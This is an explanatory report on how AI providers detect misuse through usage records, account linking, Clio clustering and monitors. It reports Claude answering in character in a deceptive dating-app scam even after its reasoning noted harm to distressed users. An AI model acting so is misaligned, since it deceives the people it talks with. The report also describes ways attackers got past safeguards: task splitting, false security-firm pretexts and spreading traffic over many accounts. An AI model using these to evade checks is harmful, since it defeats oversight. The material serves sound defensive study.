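In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. It then investigated and learned that the keys were stolen. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) traces the discovery to what the images showed and doesn't mention spending as a factor.

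Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order that let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into people who wrote the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and users who made images with them, many of which were sexual images of celebrities.

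Three of the users Microsoft sued apparently gained access unlawfully without making anything that broke its content rules. A filter that examined only prompts and images would not have flagged them, but records linking their requests to stolen keys could expose them. Content and access records therefore each caught people the other would have missed.

The case gives little indication of how large such thefts are. Microsoft alleged a loss of at least $5,000, the threshold in the computer-crime statute it sued under, and said only that its costs were well above that.

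### The espionage campaign of 2025

Speed mattered in a different way in a case that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a handful of confirmed intrusions. Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them.

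At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's website summary first gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", roughly a thousand times too high, and Anthropic corrected it a day later. An alert set to trigger at the first figure would have missed the campaign.

Anthropic used the rate of instructions mainly as evidence of whether people or software was doing the work. People cannot type several instructions a second, so software must have been sending them. The model also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggested that it was sifting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. Anthropic concluded from the speed, volume and patterns of activity that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

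People's share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people's share in those sequences was only about 3 to 5%.

The rate is good evidence of automation but poor evidence of espionage, because a security firm testing a client's defences with the same tools could produce the same traffic. The attackers told Claude that they worked for such firms, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" but does not say which signal first led to it. Its response included improving the classifiers that detect cyberattacks from content, so it evidently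 did not consider speed sufficient.

### Customers who never sleep

Several requests a second is no longer unusual. If a small company runs twenty agents and each calls the model once every ten seconds, day and night, they send two requests a second and 172,800 a day. One Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran research that continued while its operators were away, and used thirteen agents to collect documents on a schedule. Many lawful businesses now have the same pattern of activity, so an analyst can infer little from requests at four in the morning about who is awake or what they intend.

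A fixed limit on speed would therefore flag many honest customers. Changes in use are still informative on quiet accounts, where even a modest theft is large compared with normal use, but much less so on busy ones. Suppose a company's daily spending has a median of $20,000 and a median absolute deviation of $3,000. A thief who adds $900 to a typical day raises that day's score to 0.2, whereas the same $900 gave the small key described above a score of 58.

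The provider can partly solve this by calculating a baseline for each key instead of the whole account. If the company gives its invoice-reading agent its own key, requests made with that key should have long inputs and short outputs, and come from a familiar set of servers. A thief who uses the key to generate images will then stand out even if the account's total barely changes. This depends on customers using separate keys for different tasks, which the provider can encourage but often cannot enforce.

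Per-key baselines still miss an operator who spreads a little use over many accounts, because the evidence is in the connections between the accounts. Some misuse also needs very little volume. At the 1.1 cents per request calculated earlier, a fraudster could generate fifty phishing emails for 55 cents.

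## Linking accounts run by the same operator

To find an operator who spreads use over many accounts, providers usually build a network of accounts. Software links two accounts when they share something, such as a payment card, an address, a device, a timing pattern or an unusual request format. The provider treats each group of linked accounts, called a cluster, as accounts that one operator may be running.

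Investigators of other kinds of fraud also look for shared details. *29 Fake Bank Sites Caught Using the Same Contact Details* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that researchers linked 29 fraudulent banking websites through their identical routing numbers, support contacts and business listings. A routing number identifies a bank in American payments, so two unrelated banks should not have the same one. But customers of an AI provider share many details innocently. For example, thousands of students may appear in the access records under one network address because their university sends all their traffic through it.

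### How much a shared detail is worth

A shared detail is stronger evidence that one operator runs two accounts when different people rarely share it. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs of accounts. If 10,000 cards each pay for the accounts of two honest customers, as when a parent pays for a child, the chance that two accounts run by different people share a card is 10,000 in 500 billion, or 1 in 50 million. If 100,000 homes each contain two customers, the chance that two such accounts share a home address is 1 in 5 million.

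Suppose also that 50 universities have 2,000 customers each, and that each university uses a single network address. Each university has about 2 million pairs of customers (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2), so all 50 have about 100 million. Two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 5,000 chance of sharing a university address, which is 10,000 times their chance of sharing a card.

Ten dishonest operators with 1,000 accounts each would add about 5 million pairs of accounts run by the same operator. If each operator spreads its accounts evenly over ten cards, about one in ten of those pairs, or 500,000, will share a card. To keep the comparison simple, we assume that 500,000 of the 5 million pairs share a home address and 500,000 share a university network.

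| Shared detail | Unrelated pairs that share it | Same-operator pairs that share it | Proportion of links that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 10,000 | 500,000 | 98% |
| Home address | 100,000 | 500,000 | 83% |
| University network | 100 million | 500,000 | 0.5% |

Software can turn this into a weight for each kind of link:

weight = chance that two accounts of one operator share the detail ÷ chance that two unrelated accounts share it

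A shared card has a weight of 5 million, a shared home address 500,000 and a shared university network 500. These weights don't depend on how much fraud there is, but the probability that two accounts sharing a card have the same operator does. With one dishonest operator instead of ten, about 50,000 same-operator pairs would share a card and 10,000 innocent pairs still would, so five in six of the pairs sharing a card would have the same operator.

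Weak links can provide stronger evidence when combined. Suppose half of all same-operator pairs start and stop work in the same minute, and only one unrelated pair in 1,000 does. Matching times then have a weight of 500, the same as a shared network. If timing and network are independent, their combined weight is 500 × 500, or 250,000. About 250,000 same-operator pairs would then share both details, against 100,000 unrelated pairs, so 71% of the pairs sharing both would have the same operator.

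The signals used to link accounts, such as network address and timing, often aren't independent. For example, two hundred students with an assignment due at midnight will use the same network in the same hour, and many will paste in the same question. Their timing adds little evidence beyond the shared network address. Unrelated accounts can also share a request format, because thousands of developers use the same coding tools, which send the same opening instructions, so a shared format is strong evidence of a link only if the format is rare.

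### Merging strangers and splitting operators

A shared card looks much less reliable as evidence if the analyst counts accounts instead of pairs. The 10,000 innocent pairs contain 20,000 customers, while the ten operators have only 10,000 accounts in total. If the provider flagged everybody who shared a card, two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, even though 98% of the links were right. Cluster size separates the two groups in this example, since a card shared by honest customers links two accounts and an operator's card links a hundred. It may work less well in practice, because operators may run much smaller groups and companies may put a hundred employees on one card.

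Software that follows links from account to account can also merge strangers who share nothing directly. Suppose a thief pays for 100 accounts with a stolen card, and the card's owner has an account of her own. The card links her to the thief, her home address links her to her flatmate, and the flatmate's university network links them all to 2,000 students. A provider can prevent most of this by not letting a low-weight link join two clusters by itself. An analyst should also look at any single link that holds two large groups together. Dates can help distinguish the owner from the thief, because she was probably paying for her account with the card long before the thief's accounts existed.

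The opposite error is to split one operator into several. If an operator runs ten sets of 100 accounts, each set with its own card and network, the provider may mistake them for ten small operators, ban one and leave the rest running. Operators try to cause this error by varying the details that their accounts would otherwise share.

If a provider requires stronger evidence to link accounts, it will group fewer unrelated users together but miss more links between accounts run by the same operator. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A provider that investigated every case of accounts sharing a payment card would spend much of its time on families and small firms.

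### Anthropic's first distillation cases

The largest published examples of account linking involve distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to other companies covertly distilling Claude, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude.

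To accuse an organisation such as DeepSeek of operating a group of accounts, Anthropic must link the accounts to one another and then attribute the group to that organisation. Evidence for one step may be weak evidence for the other. A shared payment card suggests that two accounts have the same payer, but not that the payer works for DeepSeek.

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of linking in the DeepSeek case, where the accounts had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and synchronised traffic. Anthropic thought this looked like load balancing, in which software spreads requests across accounts so that none carries too many. It then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

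Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude by several routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic attributed them to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and signs from the infrastructure that sent the requests, and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic also had network addresses that correlated across accounts and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

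Metadata that points to a named employee is strong evidence, but Anthropic did not say which fields it used or how many accounts they covered. A weaker piece of evidence is that nearly half of the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. That fits a single operator giving an order, but many unrelated customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

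The DeepSeek cluster was the best documented but also the smallest, with just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, about four fifths.

Anthropic also gave the example of a prompt instructing the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request would look harmless, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Recognising variations by their meaning requires access to the text. Exact repetitions can link accounts without anybody reading the prompts, because software can compare short codes computed from the text.

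### Six requests a day

Anthropic described much larger campaigns in its September 2026 report, and one of them shows why linking is necessary. It found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent

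300,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 5,380 ≈ 5.6 requests a day.

The invented design firm in Lisbon sent about 400 requests on an ordinary weekday. No sensible volume alarm would flag an account for sending six requests a day, but together the accounts sent 30,000 a day, the same number as 75 such firms would send.

Anthropic did not publish how evenly the requests were spread across the accounts, but the conclusion would hold even if the spread were quite uneven. If a tenth of the accounts had carried nine tenths of the requests, they would have averaged about 50 requests a day each. The accounts may also have carried other traffic. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day, without saying how many accounts were involved. Even if all of those exchanges had gone through the same 5,380 accounts, the average would have been about 46 a day per account.

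Not every campaign was so quiet. The same division for the other campaigns with published account numbers gives very different rates:

| Lab | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |

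Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, rotated through its accounts, so the ones in use on a given day were probably busier than the average. The table counts only exchanges in which Zhipu was cleaning up reasoning captured from Claude, but Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. An alarm that compared new accounts with others of the same age might well have fired at Zhipu's and Alibaba's rates.

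Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, at over 151 million exchanges from May to July. Alibaba's software inserted the same prompt into each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A rare instruction repeated word for word strongly links the accounts that send it, but it does not show who wrote it. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the campaign and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. It did not say which billing or access records led it to Alibaba.

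The September report also gives few details about the records behind the attributions to Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic relied at least partly on the content of requests to identify Moonshot, since it described requests from people who believed they were using Kimi. It said it had observed Zhipu employees switching between models, but did not explain how it knew who they were. Anthropic claimed high confidence in all of these attributions, but the much smaller February cases show more about its methods.

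Alibaba's accounts also show how hard it is to find every account in a cluster. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The published totals also changed a great deal. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

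The June and September counts cover different but overlapping months. Even at the peak rate of 3 million a day, the additional 122 million exchanges would have taken about 41 days. Either the campaign ran near its peak for weeks after the first count ended, or Anthropic later linked Alibaba to traffic it had previously missed or attributed to someone else. Anthropic's report does not explain the difference between the two counts.

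### One account, many customers

Most of the labs went through resellers, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations", instead of opening these accounts themselves. These services sell access to American models at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

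The operator of such a cluster is the reseller, whose customers may be unrelated to one another. If a provider attributed the whole cluster to the reseller's largest customer, it would count other customers' requests as that customer's. This matters for the Alibaba figure because Anthropic found that some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the exchanges among the three companies.

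A single account can also have many unrelated users. One account in the September report was used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The same account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had drafted the whole application in about an hour. An analyst who assumed that each account had one user might have attributed all of the messages to a single virologist.

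Anthropic used registration and access records in this case. Someone had opened the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The operator logged in through proxies, which are servers that relay other machines' traffic. An account farm that Anthropic had already banned used the same proxies. A link to a known offender is useful evidence, but it still has to be weighed, since thousands of honest people may use a popular commercial proxy.

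To separate the reseller's customers, the analyst has to cluster requests instead of accounts. The analyst can link requests that belong to one continuous session, refer to the same files, or use the same language and model. The requests for the grant application would form a tight group because they share a subject and a model and were made within an hour. Metadata alone would separate the customers less well, especially if the reseller's software gave all their requests the same format.

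Even a perfect separation would not reveal the customer's name. The provider has the reseller's registration and payment details, but only the reseller knows who paid for that hour. The shop with a customer-service chatbot posed the same problem, but a shop has a contract with the provider and reasons to cooperate. Anthropic could learn about the laboratory only because the application described it.

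A company can also distil a model without opening any accounts, because some resellers save their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. The people who sent the requests in those transcripts were using Claude for their own purposes, so their usage logs would contain no sign of distillation. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, which may be how Anthropic found out.

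According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic inferred the reseller's purpose from its catalogue, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. The catalogue is suggestive, but an independent reseller might offer the same models, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly. The link between the two companies matters more, but Anthropic has not published its evidence for it.

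### Sharing indicators between providers

When a reseller spreads its requests over several AI companies and cloud platforms, each of them sees only part of the cluster of accounts. Providers can put the parts together by sharing indicators, such as network addresses, domain names or request formats, that others can search for in their own logs. Anthropic began sharing technical indicators about distillation with other labs, cloud companies and authorities in February.

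Anthropic's September report describes a fraud that no single provider could have seen in full. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people. Claude wrote the conversations, about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Other companies' models suggested replies for paid human workers and made the profile pictures. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found and published the studio's domains and app identifiers, along with a proxy address. It did not publish a comparable list for the distillation campaigns.

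According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Microsoft could see this traffic because it was OpenAI's partner, but most providers cannot see what their competitors' customers are doing.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to give labs information about distillation and help them coordinate, though a Lawfare commentary called the specific commitments underwhelming. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They advised providers to compare timing and behaviour across pools of accounts, and to look for signs such as accounts with similar registration and payment details and new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

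CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' call for "effective information-sharing" among government, industry and allied countries. SecureWorld notes that competing labs have no established way to share information, and that the agencies did not say who would set one up or what legal protection the companies would have.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a university's network address, every company that receives the list may suspect students there. If a second provider then finds suspicious accounts by searching for the first provider's indicators, its result does not independently confirm the first, and the same coincidence may have misled both. A provider should therefore record whether it found a cluster before or after it received the indicator.

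### The dispute over distillation

The accused companies have said very little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no statement by the day after the February disclosure, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic accused three months later. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold China back.

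The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and none responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the US government's July accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models "completely baseless", in a statement reported by Thairath Online. China's Commerce Ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

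After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) added that the agencies had provided no evidence. Anthropic published its own report two days after the advisory, and the Foreign Ministry objected to what it called distortion of the facts and smears against China, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

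Anthropic and the US agencies both say that distillation is a standard technique. They object to unauthorised extraction on a large scale, through false accounts and in breach of the provider's terms. The technique's wide use does not show that the 5,380 accounts were genuine, but it does weaken the claim that training on another company's outputs is wrong in itself. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also notes that distillation is not illegal. Critics see a double standard. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

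Outsiders can check some of this using public documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. These documents make the general accusation much more credible, but outsiders cannot use them to confirm that a particular set of accounts belonged to a particular lab, because the logs that could show this are private.

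The advisory provides only partly independent support. The agencies named StepFun, which Anthropic had not, and described campaigns against OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. But they also cited industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of accounts, and repeated the finding that MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld noted that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence for it.

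A provider could let an outside auditor test how well it links accounts without publishing any customer's records. The auditor would hide one kind of record, such as payment cards, and have the software cluster the accounts using the rest. If accounts in the same cluster shared cards far more often than accounts in different clusters, that would be evidence that the links were correct. The test would work less well if the operator had given every account its own card, and it could not show whether the operator was Alibaba or a reseller that Alibaba had paid.

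## When the text of conversations has to be read

A provider that has linked a group of accounts knows roughly who is acting together, but usually not what they are doing. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cases where this mattered. A team of freelancers in Russia set out to build software for a swarm of attack drones. They had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, some praising a government minister and others advertising shops. According to Anthropic, the operator used the same template for both, so a log of times and token counts would probably not have distinguished the political campaign from the advertising.

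Metadata is enough when the broken rule concerns access. Using a stolen key or opening a thousand accounts under false names breaks a provider's terms even if every request is harmless. Automation, payment fraud and coordination also leave traces outside the text, but a user's purpose seldom does. For example, someone translating a love letter and someone translating a romance scam may send requests of the same length at the same time of day.

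### Requests in the gray zone

Reading the text does not always help, because some requests look the same whoever makes them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of the threats it finds in a "gray zone", where a request may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its examples are translating a text, modifying code and creating a website.

One Russian-speaking operator wanted help with software for stealing passwords. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for components, such as code that reads a browser's stored data or uploads a file, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A developer writing a backup tool might ask for much the same code, but OpenAI had also seen the account holders post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. The operator also kept returning to the same code in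 different conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

A set of Korean-language accounts was harder to recognise one at a time. Many were active in the same short periods, and each seemed to do one technical job, such as converting a browser extension or configuring a server. A reviewer who opened only one account might have seen a routine programming task. OpenAI says it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

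Registration records can occasionally reveal an account's purpose too. In a Chinese-language phishing case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. But the address was informative only because outside security researchers had already seen it in use.

The subject of a conversation can even be misleading. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. If a classifier flagged every conversation that contained a scam message, up to three quarters of those flagged could be people trying to protect themselves.

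### Toxin research with an unclear purpose

In two cases from 2026, Anthropic had a lot of text but still could not establish what the work was for. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins from several groups of animals, then built software to optimise the toxins' properties. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also covered paralysing toxins, so the same software could have helped to design harmful compounds. The researcher cited articles on this dual use, which might reflect a scientist's ordinary caution or an interest in causing harm.

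The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme and used Claude to write its quarterly progress reports. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. That looks suspicious, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from competitors.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm. Its biological classifier let most of their work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from countries it does not serve, which it could do without settling what the work was for.

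Sometimes the text of a conversation can't show whether the work is misuse, because the user doesn't know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone who read all their notes might have reached the same conclusion.

Text was much more useful in another case that May. The classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing research on mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. The application was ostensibly from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The text of this single request described both the experiment and the place, which was enough for Anthropic to start an investigation. It found a platform that gave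 dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

Such findings are a small part of what a reviewer sees. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

### How Clio sorts conversations

No team of people can read the millions of messages that users send to a large provider each day. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, has a model do most of the reading instead. Other companies and researchers had already built similar tools for other kinds of text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out a process with five main steps:

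1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary software counts the number of turns, while a model answers questions such as what task the user wanted done. For one invented conversation, the answer might be "suggest search keywords for pages about garden sheds".
2. **Embed.** Software turns that answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Find popular search terms for a shed retailer" would get a similar list, although it shares few words with the first answer.
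3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. **Arrange.** Clio places thousands of small clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down.

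The analyst sees the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to search for. For example, an analyst who notices an unexpectedly large cluster about garden sheds may ask why it is there. A keyword search for "malware" finds only what the analyst already had in mind.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages from a known list of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

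The 94% measures how well Clio recognises topics, not how well it finds misuse. About 1,170 chats ended up in the wrong category. These errors hardly affect an estimate of how many people use Claude for coding, but they could hide an operator responsible for one conversation in a thousand. The artificial chats may also have been tidier than real ones, since a model wrote each one to fit a topic.

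### What Anthropic found with Clio

For safety work, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy layers so that a few authorised staff can trace a cluster of conversations to the accounts involved. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases that ended in bans.

In the first case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded that a network of automated accounts was using the free version of Claude to produce spam. In the second case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content but does not usually ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In the third case, several accounts with a large amount of suspicious traffic turned out to be reselling access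 to Claude.

Clio grouped some of these requests even though their wording varied too much for a simple text search to match them. This is its main advantage over the exact comparisons that can link accounts without anyone reading their prompts. But all three cases involved coordination or resale, which also leave traces in metadata. Tamkin and colleagues do not report whether timing, payments or network addresses would have exposed the same accounts.

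Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse, such as after the October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer and before that year's American elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Clio finds patterns that recur in many conversations, so a single extremely dangerous question may never become part of a cluster. The chikungunya application is the sort of case that Clio could miss but a classifier examining each request could catch. Clio also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts that appear in a Clio cluster, since an innocent user may have written something similar to the offenders' text.

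### Checking the safety classifiers

Clio can also help a provider find where its classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they then compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship.

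Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so differences in the ratings accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. Agreement on individual conversations could be worse, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in averages. The comparison also treats the Claude model's ratings as correct. If that model and the classifiers missed the same kinds of misuse, they would agree and both be wrong.

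The disagreements were more informative than the overall figure. Classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic prohibits tracking individuals. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networks, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Software that does not recognise the game can misclassify its lists of weapons, attacks and damage as violent content.

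Classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Grouping the conversations showed which kinds the classifiers needed training on. Without the clusters, an engineer might have seen these errors as unrelated.

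### The dating-app network

Since 2024, providers have published many more cases of misuse than descriptions of how they search conversations. The Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps is one of the most useful cases because little was wrong with its individual conversations. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Their 2.36 million messages average roughly 36 per persona per day. A lawful companion app, whose customers know they are talking to software, could easily produce the same figures.

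The text looked lawful too. The operator's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The messages were fraudulent because the studio advertised its apps as fully human. It mixed the personas with paid human workers, about three personas to each worker, and the workers handled tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls. Users paid for more messages and matches without being able to tell which profiles were real.

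In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm from the deception, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude still answered in character. A provider could search for such reasoning as a warning sign, although Anthropic's sample suggests it would appear in few conversations.

There was better evidence outside the flirtatious chats. The studio's developer documentation described a feature that became active only while an app store was reviewing the app, and the studio had also used Claude to help build the apps. Someone reading the programming work would have been much more likely to recognise the fraud than someone reading the chats. Anthropic does not say which of the two led it to the network.

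Most of the accounts belonged to resellers' networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general detection of account abuse. Anthropic could therefore have banned the accounts based on metadata alone, without anyone discovering what they were for. The users would have remained unaware, and the other AI companies whose models the studio used would have had no warning.

### Experiments on tasks split into pieces

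Several operators in the September report each spread a project over many sessions. Claude refused nine of an Iranian operator's ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into smaller tasks in later sessions. Cases like this show that splitting up the work can succeed, but not how often a provider would catch it, because the provider doesn't know about the operators it missed. In an experiment, researchers know which requests are harmful, so they can count the misses.

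In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector could distinguish pieces of forbidden biology and cybersecurity questions from pieces of harmless questions on similar subjects that leading models readily answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

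A widely used safety classifier scored 0.60 when it checked one request at a time, and 0.76 after it was trained on examples of the same kind. The researchers then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests and had two models each read up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests together. The larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while the smaller model's rose by only 0.03.

Every detector in the test raised more false alarms as harmless requests became a larger share of a harmful user's history. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because later harmless requests could not displace the evidence. But the experiment assumed that the provider could trace all the requests to one user, which an operator with many accounts tries to prevent.

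Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They divided each hacking task among several accounts and hid the parts in a stream of ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. A standard monitor scored each conversation alone. A second monitor used those scores and also grouped conversations from different accounts that had similar meanings as they arrived. When a group had collected enough moderately suspicious material, a model read the most suspicious parts together. The method resembles Clio's, except that it runs while the conversations are happening, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

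| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Hacking tasks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

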